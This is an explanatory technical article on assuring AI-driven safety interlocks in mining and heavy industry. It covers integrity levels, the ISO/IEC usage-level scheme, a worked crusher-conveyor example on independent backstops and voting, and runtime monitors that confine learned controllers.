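# Assuring AI-driven safety interlocks in mining, manufacturing and other heavy industry: who authorises automatic actions, what records are kept, and who can override them

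## What a safety interlock does and where AI enters it

A safety interlock stops equipment, or prevents it from starting, when a specified dangerous condition is present. For example, it may cut power to a press when somebody opens the guard, or shut off a furnace's fuel when the flame goes out. Mines, factories and chemical plants have long built interlocks from switches, relays and controllers running fixed logic, which engineers can inspect and test part by part. Some sites now also use artificial intelligence. A neural network may judge from a camera image whether a person is too close to a machine, or a learned controller may run the process that the interlock guards. Assurance means establishing, with evidence, that the interlock will still protect people, and deciding who is responsible when it acts or fails to act.

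### From sensor to final device

An interlock needs a sensor, some logic and a final device. On a conveyor that feeds rock into a crusher, for example, a laser scanner sweeps the floor beside the belt and signals a safety controller when something enters a marked zone. The controller opens a contactor, the heavy electrical switch that supplies the motor. The motor loses power and a brake holds the belt. In a chemical plant, the final device is more often a valve.

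The safety function is the whole chain from sensing to stopping the belt, and it is only as reliable as its least reliable part. Even perfect detection won't stop the belt if the contactor has welded shut. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also includes the electricity and compressed air that the parts need to work. It counts speed as part of performance, so a stop that comes after the person has reached the belt is a failure.

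The scanner here sets off a trip, an automatic protective action. The other kind of interlock only prevents a machine from starting until a condition is met. For example, the motor stays off, whatever button the operator presses, unless the gate is shut and the zone is empty. HSE uses the word "interlock" only for this second kind, though the broader usage covers both. A start condition clears by itself once the gate closes, but under HSE's guidance a trip should not clear by itself unless the designer can justify it. Somebody has to reset it deliberately, and the reset permits a restart without causing one. This matters on the conveyor because a person who has vanished from the scanner's field may be lying on the belt.

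The trip takes the equipment to a safe state, in which the hazard is controlled. For the conveyor, that means a stationary belt with the power off. Stopping is not always safe, and some protection requires starting something and keeping it going. HSE's examples include emergency cooling and injecting a chemical that slows a reaction. Such measures depend heavily on power and pumps, whereas a spring-applied brake still works when the power fails.

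### Why control and protection stay apart

Most of a plant's automation is separate from its interlocks. The process control system keeps speeds, levels and temperatures in their normal range and runs the start-up and shutdown sequences. On the conveyor, it matches the belt's speed to the crusher's capacity. The protective layer may do nothing visible for months, then act when the process leaves its safe limits or a person enters a dangerous area.

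Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance on the subject from an industry group called the 61508 Association, gives five reasons for keeping the layers separate. The most important is common cause failure, in which one event, such as a dead power supply or a shared software fault, disables both the control system and the safety system. Separation also lets engineers freely change control software, which they do far more often than they change safety software. It makes the safety system easier to validate, reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound, and gives the safety system some protection from intruders and from accidental changes on the control side.

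The two systems can be fully or only partly separate. Fully separate systems share nothing and often come from different suppliers. Less separate systems exchange data over a simple link, or share a network and an engineering workstation. In the least separate arrangement, one controller runs both. The 61508 Association does not rule out a shared controller, but warns that it may need significant extra technical and organisational measures.

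The argument for a separate protective layer is stronger when the control system includes a learned model. Operators will want to retrain the model, and it can lose accuracy even if nobody changes it, as the process drifts away from the data it was trained on. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other American and allied agencies, lists this drift among the risks of AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. A protective layer with its own sensors and logic does not have to lose accuracy when the model does.

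### Demands, failures and integrity levels

A demand is an occasion when the dangerous condition arises and the interlock is needed. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safety function fails on such an occasion. With a PFD of 0.01, the function fails on average once in a hundred demands. PFD suits functions that are rarely needed. HSE limits this "low-demand" mode to one demand a year. For functions needed more often, engineers count dangerous failures per hour.

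A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously its makers must develop it. The low-demand ranges below come from the process-industry standard, as reproduced by the instrument maker PR electronics. The right-hand column restates each upper limit in the plainer form used by Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer.

| SIL | PFD in low-demand mode | Dangerous failures, at most |
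|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 1 in 10 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 1 in 100 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 demands |

Higher levels also bring stricter rules on how many faults the hardware must tolerate, how many of its own faults it must detect and how the software is written. A SIL on a sensor's data sheet does not carry over to the installation, so HSE expects the site to confirm the level for the complete function, including the contactor and brake.

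For conventional hardware, the PFD can largely be calculated from the rate of hidden faults and the time between proof tests. Hidden faults are those nobody notices until a demand arrives or a technician runs a proof test, a periodic check meant to expose them. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and the site tests every T years, a faulty device stays in service for half a test interval on average, so the PFD is roughly λT/2. With one hidden fault every fifty years and yearly tests, the PFD is roughly 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01.

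That formula does not account for a neural network that is in perfect working order but does not recognise a crouching man in a dusty coat. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä (2023), in *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles*, give the standard definition of a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from some cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like. A proof test that checks only whether the camera is switched on and the relay clicks will not detect such a failure.

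Three standards govern most of this work:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems.
- IEC 61511 covers safety systems in the process industries, where HSE treats it as good practice.
- ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, and grades them by performance levels from a to e instead of SILs.

AI does not fit easily into any of them. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) is guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution. It notes that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proof that a system behaves deterministically, and that AI developers use very different methods from those the conventional standards recommend. The IET says developers will have to argue for safety in some other way, but acknowledges that there is no agreed good practice for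 doing so yet.

### Four places where AI enters

AI enters a safety interlock most directly through recognition, where a model decides from sensor data whether a hazard is present. The Czech company Invanta sells a camera sensor that does this. *Safer industry thanks to AI* (Invanta, 2025) announced the sensor's certification to SIL 1, which the company calls a world first for a camera sensor. When the sensor detects a person in a critical zone, it can stop the machine, prevent the machine from starting or sound a warning. The trade weekly Technický týdeník describes a graded version, in which a robot slows when someone enters an orange zone and stops when they enter a red one.

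The attraction of AI is fewer false stops, meaning trips when no danger exists. Invanta's founder, Vít Rašovský, described one installation in Easy Engineering's *How to choose. Why do clients choose Invanta's products / solutions?*. A cement plant had tried light barriers, but insects, falling leaves, rain and strong sunlight kept interfering with them, and forklift drivers had to climb down to restore the barrier after each passage. An AI camera replaced the barriers. This is a supplier's account of its own product and gives no figures for missed detections, and SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure in ten demands. The idea is older than the current products. *Innovative Safety Interventions*, a feasibility study by US mine-safety researchers, reported promising first tests, in daylight, of video software that detected a person near a conveyor.

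A model can also predict a hazard before it occurs. Autocar Professional's *Skoda uses AI-driven camera system to identify maintenance needs on assembly line* describes a camera system, known as Magic Eye, that monitors assembly line equipment at Škoda's main plant in Mladá Boleslav and picks out irregularities that call for maintenance. Such a system usually gives advice, and a person decides whether to act on it. If a site relies on that person for safety, the person becomes part of the safety function, and HSE's working figure for an operator in a well-designed system is one failure in ten demands. A single product can both advise and act, though. Intel (2023) describes a conveyor product that warns managers of coming belt breakages and can also stop the belt by itself when a worker gets too close.

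Third, AI can run the equipment while a conventional interlock guards it. The best-documented case is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan, where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company trained a model by trial and error on a simulator, then had operators review its recommendations for six months and enter the accepted ones by hand. The model got direct control only after that. In early 2022 it ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover, and Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, announced its formal adoption the following year. It has now run for more than four years. ENEOS's Yoshiro Sakura said the model "was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits constrain it, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active,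 and operators can switch it off.

Yokogawa sponsored that article, which doesn't give the number of interlock trips over the four years, the first figure a safety engineer would ask for. An error by a recognition model leaves a person unprotected, while an error by a control model creates a demand on a separate interlock. HSE therefore wants designers to allow for control-system failures that could raise the demand rate.

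The newest kind of AI to enter industrial control is the language-model agent, software that takes an instruction in ordinary words and carries it out through a series of its own actions. In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had such an agent write a control program for a sorting conveyor, install it on a small computer and start it, with no human step after the initial instruction. This was a bench demonstration in which three coloured lights stood in for the motor, the position sensor and the robot arm. The agent wrote fixed logic, which then controlled the outputs without the agent's moment-by-moment involvement. Liu and colleagues regard that as the safeguard, but warn that a model's fabrications could lead to control failures or physical accidents. Fixed logic can be wrong, and an agent that can rewrite the control program could also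 rewrite an interlock held in the same controller. CISA and its partners say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

### Authority, records and challenge

Under the same guidance, humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. This raises three practical questions at every stage from design to repair.

It is fairly clear who authorises a laser scanner's automatic stops, because the engineer who drew the zone and the manager who accepted the installation approved them all in advance. By contrast, nobody wrote down the rule by which a neural network tells a person from a heap of rock, so whoever approves the network is approving behaviour they have tested in only a sample of situations.

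Investigators need a record of what the camera captured and what the model inferred from it, both after a trip and after an injury where the interlock did not trip. CISA asks operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and to log the AI under an identity distinct from any ordinary machine or user. It acknowledges that even with these logs, an AI decision can be difficult to trace or explain.

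Finality is the extent to which an automatic decision stands until an authorised person changes it. It depends on whether anyone can override the decision or contest it afterwards. Operators at Yokkaichi can take control back from the model, and few people would object to that. Letting a shift crew cancel a protective stop is harder to justify, particularly if the crew has sat through several false stops.

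### The crusher conveyor

The site in this example is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. Two devices can each stop the crusher's feed conveyor. One is a camera system whose neural network recognises people, and the other is a conventional laser scanner that responds to anything in its zone. Such scanners are established products, and TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* is about a model approved for outdoor use.

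A person enters the danger zone once every two years. If the belt keeps running, one entry in five is fatal. Without protection, this gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 deaths a year, or one a decade. The site's target is 0.0001 a year, a thousand times lower, so the protection as a whole may fail on no more than one entry in a thousand. A SIL 1 function alone would leave between 0.001 and 0.01 deaths a year, at least ten times the target.

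Half an entry a year is below HSE's limit of one, so the low-demand table applies. Whether it continues to apply depends on the crew as much as on the equipment. If people started stepping in every month to clear blockages, the site would leave low-demand mode and the unprotected rate would rise to 2.4 deaths a year, even with the same equipment.

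## Deciding what role the AI may have

Before a site sets a reliability target for an AI system or tests it, someone must decide what the system may do. The camera at the crusher could stop the belt by itself, warn an operator who then presses the stop button, or collect footage that engineers use to redraw the scanner's zone. The hardware would be much the same in each case, but failing to see a person could be fatal if the crew relies on the camera to stop the belt, and would be harmless if the camera only collects footage. The role therefore determines how much evidence the site needs.

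The site should also ask whether the job needs AI at all. CISA advises operators to check first whether an established technology already meets their needs. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. An interlock belongs to the second group. If the site can reroute a walkway so that nobody has a reason to approach the belt, it should do that before relying on either the scanner or the camera.

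### Usage levels and technology classes

The main published scheme for this decision is in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469 that offers guidance but sets no requirements. The two international standards bodies acknowledge that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the same text, for use in India.

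The scheme sorts each use of AI in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI does and how directly it can affect a safety function. The examples in the right-hand column apply the levels to the crusher site.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the crusher |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | The camera's network stops the belt, and the site relies on it to do so |
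| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A network checks the safety camera for a dirty lens |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a function that can decide automatically | A model drafts the safety controller's logic |
| B2 | Helps only to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | A model drafts the software for a fault display |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller overfeeds the crusher, so people step in more often to clear blockages |
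| D | Stays outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have segregated it and limited its behaviour | A network on a separate computer forecasts next week's output |

The technology class describes how far existing safety methods can deal with the AI. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify further methods to cover the rest. In class III, nobody knows an adequate set of methods.

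According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, AI can belong to class I if it is a simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand, or a learned model if engineers can analyse and verify what it has learned. The parameters of a neural network are often too complex for that, so most deep networks belong to class II or III, even when the software library that runs them is in class I.

The six levels and three classes combine to give three outcomes. Existing standards apply to every class at level D, and class I technology can also follow them at levels A1 to C. Class II technology at those levels needs the risk-reduction concepts of those standards plus extra methods suited to the level, such as additional testing and supervision. For class III technology at the same levels, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published the report. They also require learning to end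 during development at every level except D, where systems may go on learning in service.

The scheme gives no figure for how much extra testing is enough. A system belongs in class II rather than class III if the extra methods achieve "the necessary risk reduction", which varies from site to site. The same network could fall into class II where missing one person in ten is acceptable and into class III where the limit is one in a thousand. A supplier therefore cannot state the class on a data sheet.

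### Where the camera belongs

The level of a camera that trips the belt depends on whether the site needs it to reach the accepted level of risk. If it does, the camera is at level A1, since the AI decides and the belt stops. ISO/IEC also assign level C to any AI technique that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the accepted level of risk. The camera is therefore at level C if the laser scanner alone would still keep failures to one entry in a thousand, even if the wiring is identical to that of a level A1 camera.

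Letting the camera cancel the scanner's trip belongs in A1, regardless of the arithmetic. Managers tired of stops caused by falling rock may want the camera to do this whenever it sees no person. But if the camera misses someone, that person loses the scanner's protection as well, whereas the scanner would still act if the camera could only add stops.

A site making this decision today can use the scheme but has no finished set of requirements. A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing a three-part successor, TS 22440, for ISO and IEC. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 offers guidance, as proposed in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, and Part 3 gives examples. The IET reported in 2024 that publication was planned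 for 2026. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, also describe the series as a committee draft under development and know of no existing standard on the subject.

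### The case for keeping AI out

The case for exclusion rests on what engineers can prove. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains the difficulty in detail. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote the report for the UK's nuclear regulator, so it is advice to the regulator, not the regulator's own policy.

Adelard argues that nobody can write down everything that counts as a person in a camera image. If engineers could, they could probably program the detector without AI. The training images therefore serve as the specification, so any gaps in them are gaps in the specification. Testing cannot close those gaps, because a network's output can change abruptly between similar images. Passing tests on two images does not guarantee that it will pass on a third that lies between them. Errors are also hard to fix. If a test shows that the network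 misses a man in a dusty coat, engineers can retrain it with more images of dusty coats, but retraining changes its behaviour on every other image and may introduce new errors. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot at present achieve as low a probability of failure on demand as conventional software.

The usual SIL calculation doesn't help, because it leaves out software failures. This point comes from *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report that the assurance company DNV prepared for Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. Safety standards impose such strict rules on writing and checking software that engineers treat the chance of a dangerous software fault as negligible compared with that of a hardware fault, so the formula λT/2 can cover hardware alone. That assumption isn't justified for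 a neural network, so the site has to establish the network's rate of missed detections another way.

Markussen and colleagues add that safety functions in the petroleum industry have fairly simple logic, which makes the added complexity of AI hard to justify. They do not expect AI in those functions in the near future. They see more room for it in control systems backed by an independent safety function. If that function has its own sensors, and a few measurements such as pressure and temperature fully describe the safe limits, the operator may be able to argue, without proving anything about the AI itself, that the AI cannot make the process unsafe. The IET thinks AI could improve safety but finds it "questionable" whether anyone could trust it enough to replace conventional safety systems. It asks for a mechanism that keeps the AI's output within safe bounds.

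CISA and its partner agencies are cautious for a related reason. Their guidance of December 2025 is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and it asks them to:

- understand AI and its particular risks
- judge whether a given use in operational technology is worthwhile
- set up governance and testing
- build in human oversight and ways to fail safely

The agencies warn against letting large language models make safety decisions because the models tend to produce plausible but false information. This warning applies to AI "such as LLMs" and does not clearly cover a camera network with one narrow task. In the same passage, the agencies warn more mildly that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently.

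CISA also distinguishes passive from active AI. A passive system makes recommendations, which staff can put through the site's existing procedure for approving changes. An active system influences control directly, and problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA therefore wants operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and the delays that AI can introduce. The agencies describe every action under the guidance as voluntary, and the guidance does not override existing legal duties.

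The advice to keep a human in the loop suits a controller that adjusts a valve every few minutes better than it suits an interlock, because a person who has stepped up to a moving belt cannot wait for an operator to confirm the stop. Requiring confirmation before the belt starts is more sensible, since a delay then only holds up production.

### The case for admitting it

People who would allow AI under certain conditions compare it with a site's existing protection, which may be poor. Some dangers have no conventional sensor. A pressure switch only has to measure pressure, but no single measurement can distinguish a person lying on a belt from the rock around them. The IET accepts that the benefit of AI may well outweigh an occasional wrong decision where it detects serious threats that nothing could detect before, or where a wrong decision would do little harm. It also thinks AI may decide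 more reliably than people in tasks where people are prone to error. It is much less willing to accept occasional errors where the consequences are severe and engineers already have experience with conventional digital protection.

The alternative to AI is often a person with a stop button. According to Markussen and colleagues, safety standards recommend assuming that a barrier that a person must activate cuts risk by a factor of ten at most. On the conveyor, an attendant could therefore reduce deaths from 0.1 a year to 0.01. A camera that just meets SIL 1 would nominally do the same, without getting tired. Either would leave the risk a hundred times higher than the site's target, so there is a case for adding a camera to other protection but not for relying on it alone. Markussen and colleagues can imagine a similar step offshore in the longer term, with AI also triggering safety functions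 that only people trigger today.

Excluding AI from safety functions can also hide a dependence on it. The separation that Markussen and colleagues prefer works only if something independent of the AI can detect that the process has become unsafe. They describe a growing grey area of complex control functions that must work continuously to keep people safe. For instance, shutting down the system that holds a floating drilling rig in position does not make the rig safe. Banning AI from everything labelled a safety function would still allow it in such control systems, where the rules for software are looser. Openly admitting it as part of a safety function would at least subject it to the stricter rules.

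The law does not always require operators to exclude AI either. Adelard points out that British nuclear operators have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If an AI system removes more risk than it introduces, and the remaining risk is tolerable, operators could justify using it even though it is less reliable than conventional software. Adelard expects the justification to cover the whole arrangement of people, equipment and procedures, since confidence in the AI component alone is unlikely to be enough.

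Practice has already moved a little in this direction. Invanta's camera sensor was certified to SIL 1 in 2025, though that falls well short of what the crusher needs. The certification does not contradict the DNV forecast, which concerned offshore petroleum.

Neither side in these documents proposes making a neural network people's only protection from a severe hazard. They disagree about how much credit to give a network when no conventional sensor can do its job. The case for excluding AI from the crusher's interlock is strong because a conventional sensor exists for it. A site whose only other protection is an attendant keeping watch has a better reason to use AI, provided that it can measure how often the AI fails.

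### When advice becomes action

The safety of limiting AI to advice depends on people judging each piece of advice for themselves. Adelard divides AI systems into four levels of autonomy: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. At the advice level, a person has to review each suggestion and actively accept it. Adelard gives several reasons why that review tends to weaken. People overestimate what the system can do, or assume it has considered everything they can see themselves. They may doubt their own ability to do a complex task. People who come to trust the system on easy cases also trust it on hard ones, and may keep trusting it after its accuracy declines. A company may also have bought the system so it could employ less skilled operators, who are less able to spot its mistakes.

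The opposite failure also occurs. Operators may start to ignore a sensor that raises many false alarms, even when an alarm is real. People can also override a system that is right. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a driver who does not know about black ice takes over from an automated car because its caution seems unnecessary.

For an emergency stop, restricting the AI to advice can make protection worse. Suppose the crusher camera only lights a warning in the control room, and an operator has to press the stop button. If the camera misses one person in ten and the operator misses one warning in ten, the belt stops in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9). With the same camera wired directly to the contactor, it stops in 90%. This calculation assumes that the operator looks at the belt only when the light comes on, which is how people behave once they have learned to rely on a warning.

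An AI's advice can also weaken a safety function that the AI has no direct connection to. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use AI analysis of equipment data to justify testing less often, which leaves dangerous faults hidden for longer. By the formula λT/2, a device with one hidden fault every fifty years has a PFD of about 0.01 with yearly tests. If the site accepts a model's advice to test every two years, the PFD rises to 0.02 × 2 / 2 = 0.02. The interlock is then twice as likely to fail when needed, although its design hasn't changed. A model whose advice has that effect belongs at level C, regardless of how its supplier labels it.

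The hydrogen system of Flehmig and colleagues is harder to classify. Their AI forecasts how hydrogen leaking during a ship's refuelling will spread, and gives operators a map with confidence bounds. A separate emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, triggers at the lowest concentration that can burn. Flehmig and colleagues place the forecast at level D because it has no part in the shutdown. But the forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid the shutdown. ISO and IEC give a change in how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C. The two systems can also share sensors, so one faulty sensor could cause errors in both. The independent shutdown still limits the harm from bad advice, but level C seems more accurate.

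A company may also start by having the AI only give advice, planning to give it control later. At Yokkaichi, operators reviewed the model's recommendations for six months before the company let it move the valves. A trial like that gives useful evidence about normal running but much less about rare dangers, which may not occur in six months. At the crusher, where there is one entry every two years, a six-month trial would most likely include none.

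### A decision procedure

A site can settle the role by working through these steps in order:

1. Look for a design change or a conventional device that meets the safety target without AI. If there is one, make it the safety function and keep the AI outside.
2. Remove the AI on paper. If the remaining protection misses the target, treat the AI as part of the safety function.
3. List what the AI can prevent as well as what it can trigger. If it can cancel or delay a protective stop, or clear one, treat it as level A1.
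4. Find out what people do with its advice. If they usually follow it, assess the AI as though it acted directly.
5. Decide the technology class for the risk reduction the site needs. If no adequate methods exist, allow the AI only at level D.
6. Keep language models out of safety decisions, and allow learning in service only at level D.

For the conveyor, the laser scanner becomes the safety function, provided it can meet the target of one failure in a thousand entries by itself. The camera may also stop the belt automatically, but the site does not count those stops towards the target. The camera cannot cancel a stop by the scanner or reset a trip, and its network does not learn in service. It is therefore at level C. Its place in class II is provisional because engineers still have to show that testing can establish how well it recognises people. If the scanner falls short of the target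 and the site needs the camera to make up the difference, the camera moves to level A1, and the site has to prove how often the camera fails.

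## Setting the reliability target and designing a backstop

The site planned to make the laser scanner its safety function, provided that the scanner could meet the target alone. Suppose the scanner function, from the laser to the brake, has a PFD of 0.01, ten times the limit. The site then has to rely on the camera too, which moves the camera to usage level A1. The scanner becomes a backstop, a conventional safety function that protects people if the AI fails. Whether the two together meet the target depends on how often both fail on the same occasion.

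### From hazard analysis to a number

For process plants, the first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) set out the contents of a hazard analysis. Engineers describe each hazardous event and its causes, including human error, and estimate its likelihood and consequences. They cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and record the demand rates they assume. Maintenance matters a great deal at the crusher because a jammed belt gives people a reason to approach.

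The required PFD is the risk the site will accept divided by the risk without protection, which for the crusher is 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. An error in either input makes the required PFD wrong too. If people enter the zone every year instead of every two years, for example, it falls to 0.0005. Experienced organisations get such inputs wrong. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) describes an electrical fault in 2008 at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis.

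The site then divides the task, claiming a PFD of 0.1 for the camera and 0.01 for the scanner. If their failures are independent, both miss the person in one in 1,000 entries (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001), which exactly meets the target. The IEC accepts such combinations in principle, and gives the example of a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system together meeting a SIL 3 requirement.

Independence means the camera is no more likely to miss a person when the scanner has failed than at any other time. Dust breaks this condition because a thick cloud from the crusher can scatter the scanner's laser and hide the person from the camera at the same time. The combined PFD is then the scanner's PFD multiplied by the share of scanner failures in which the camera also fails.

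| Share of scanner failures in which the camera also fails | Combined PFD | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 30% (dust sometimes blinds both) | 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 100% (the camera adds nothing) | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.001 |

At 30%, the site misses its target by a factor of three, although neither device has become less reliable. The camera still misses one person in ten overall and the scanner one in a hundred, so testing each separately would give the same results as before. Dust that blinds both devices on about one entry in 450 is enough to cause this. With an entry every two years, that happens about once in 900 years, so the site would almost certainly not discover the problem from its own accident record.

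### How much credit the camera can have

Before multiplying anything, the site has to check whether it may claim 0.1 for the camera. IEC 61511 limits the credit for a protective layer that runs in the ordinary control system and does not meet the standard. It expresses credit as a risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the PFD. The 2003 edition required a factor below 10, while the 2016 edition allows exactly 10. This explanation of the clause comes from a podcast by Ed Marszal, who has long worked on the standard and is president of Kenexis, a safety consultancy. The 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, is still the one in the set that IEC (2026) sells.

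The camera's 0.1 is therefore at the limit, and to claim more risk reduction the site would have to build the layer to the standard. The limit formally applies to control systems in process plants, but it is still a reasonable ceiling for a neural network watching a mine conveyor if nobody developed the camera under a functional safety standard. A SIL 1 certificate would strengthen the case for claiming more, but alone it supports only a PFD just under 0.1. Marszal adds that a site can claim the factor of 10 only if the equipment can achieve it at the site's actual test interval and the site documents the function.

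The 2016 edition also limits how many protection layers a site may credit within one control system. The limit is one further layer if a fault in that system starts the dangerous sequence, and two if something else does. Without this rule, a site could run three checks on the same computer, claim a failure probability of 0.1 for each and multiply them to report 0.001. Marszal's fault-tree calculations support the limit. Two layers that share only a processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but the shared processor keeps a combined system from reaching 1,000.

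The American standard ISA-84.91.03 now covers protection layers that sit outside the formal safety system but are credited with reducing risk. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, sites that rely heavily on control-system interlocks or loosely managed safeguards may find gaps. In Britain, HSE expects control and safety to be independent wherever reasonably practicable, even for low-integrity functions.

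### What the two devices share

The IEC requires engineers to assess protective layers for independence, diversity, physical separation and common causes of failure, and to show that joint failures are rare enough to meet the overall target. The camera and scanner may share a contactor, a power supply, a network and the air in front of them, even though they look separate on a site plan.

The contactor could be the worst of these. If both devices open the same contactor and it sticks on one demand in a thousand, that fault alone uses up the whole target. Two contactors in series, one for each device, solve this because either can cut the motor's supply. Both devices still rely on the same brake, so the site has to count brake failures separately.

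A general power cut is safe because it stops the motor and applies the brake, but losing only the sensors' supply may not be. If the belt runs whenever the controller receives no alarm, a failure of the shared supply disables both devices and the belt keeps running. The controller should require a continuous "clear" signal from each device, so that a lost supply, a cut cable or a failed network switch stops the belt. A frozen computer might keep sending "clear", so the signal should include a counter that has to keep changing.

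Separate sensors can also have the same weakness. Marszal gives the example of two flow meters on one pipe, where the same fluid can plug both meters' connections even though each meter has its own. The crusher's camera and scanner both need light to pass through the air, so dust or fog can make both fail. A switch on the access gate would not have that problem. For protecting accelerators, Sakharov recommends channels that measure different quantities and use different signal paths and power sources.

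A second AI is a weak backstop because it often fails when the first one does. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports tests on pairs of AI agents. When both ran on the same model, one failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. They failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Using different models reduced the overlap but didn't remove it. The percentages don't carry over to person detectors, but the reason for the overlap probably does. If two cameras run the same network, gaps in its training images affect both.

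Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call it naive to multiply the failure probabilities of different AI channels. They accept that diverse channels are generally more reliable than a single one, but they see no feasible way to prove that the channels fail independently, and no strong reason to believe it. Some scenes are hard for any detector, and developers keep finding more of them.

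One partial remedy is to sort test data by common cause and estimate failure rates separately in each group, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests. At the crusher, this would mean testing in dust and in clear air and comparing the results. The paper acknowledges that joint failures are so rare that their dependence is difficult to estimate. Where the site can't estimate it, it is safer to assume high dependence and check whether the design still meets the target.

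### Stopping on either signal, or on a vote

The calculation so far assumes that either device can stop the belt. The camera and the scanner each open their own contactor, so the belt stops if they disagree. This protects people from any failure that affects only one sensor, but not from dust that blinds both. It also means that a false alarm from either device stops the belt.

Stopping the belt only when both devices agree would reduce false stops, but it would also let the camera cancel the scanner's trip. With the same PFDs and independent failures, the belt would fail to stop on 1 − (0.9 × 0.99) = 0.109 of entries, about eleven times the rate with the scanner alone.

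A two-out-of-three vote is a common compromise, but it works well only when the channels are about equally good. If the site adds a second AI camera, also with a PFD of 0.1, and stops the belt when any two devices detect someone, the vote fails on 0.0118 of entries even if all failures are independent. This is slightly worse than the scanner alone, because the belt keeps running when both cameras miss a person, even if the scanner detects them.

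Comparison also depends on the channels failing differently, because it reveals a fault only when they disagree. *SafeDSE* (2026), a paper on choosing safety architectures, lists the assumptions behind common patterns, including that two compared channels do not share a systematic fault. If both networks mistake a crouching man for a rock, they agree, and the comparison does not detect the error.

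Disagreement between channels is itself a reason to be careful. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes an orchard robot that could stop if one channel detects a person and another finds no high-visibility vest within 4 metres. Trying to settle the disagreement before stopping can be fatal. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian its sensors had been detecting for more than five seconds. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the software favoured first one sensor and then another, and its label for her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and other categories. It never established her path. An interlock on a conveyor can avoid this because it can stop the conveyor without identifying what has entered the zone.

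### Confining the AI, or falling back from it

Where AI runs the equipment, a simple monitor can confine it. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a version for self-driving cars that works as follows:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks the action against fixed safety limits and lets it through if it passes.
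3. If it fails, the monitor sends the limits back and asks the AI for another proposal.
4. If that fails too, the monitor imposes its own safe action.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the result is always safe under three conditions. The check must never pass an unsafe action. A safe action must always be available and must lead to a state where another is available. The system must also stay within the operating conditions for which engineers verified the monitor. The proof does not depend on how good the AI is.

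At the crusher, a learned controller might set the belt's speed while a monitor with its own level sensor stops the feed if the crusher is about to overfill. This would protect against a bad speed command, whatever caused it, but it wouldn't protect a person on the belt, because a level sensor can't detect people.

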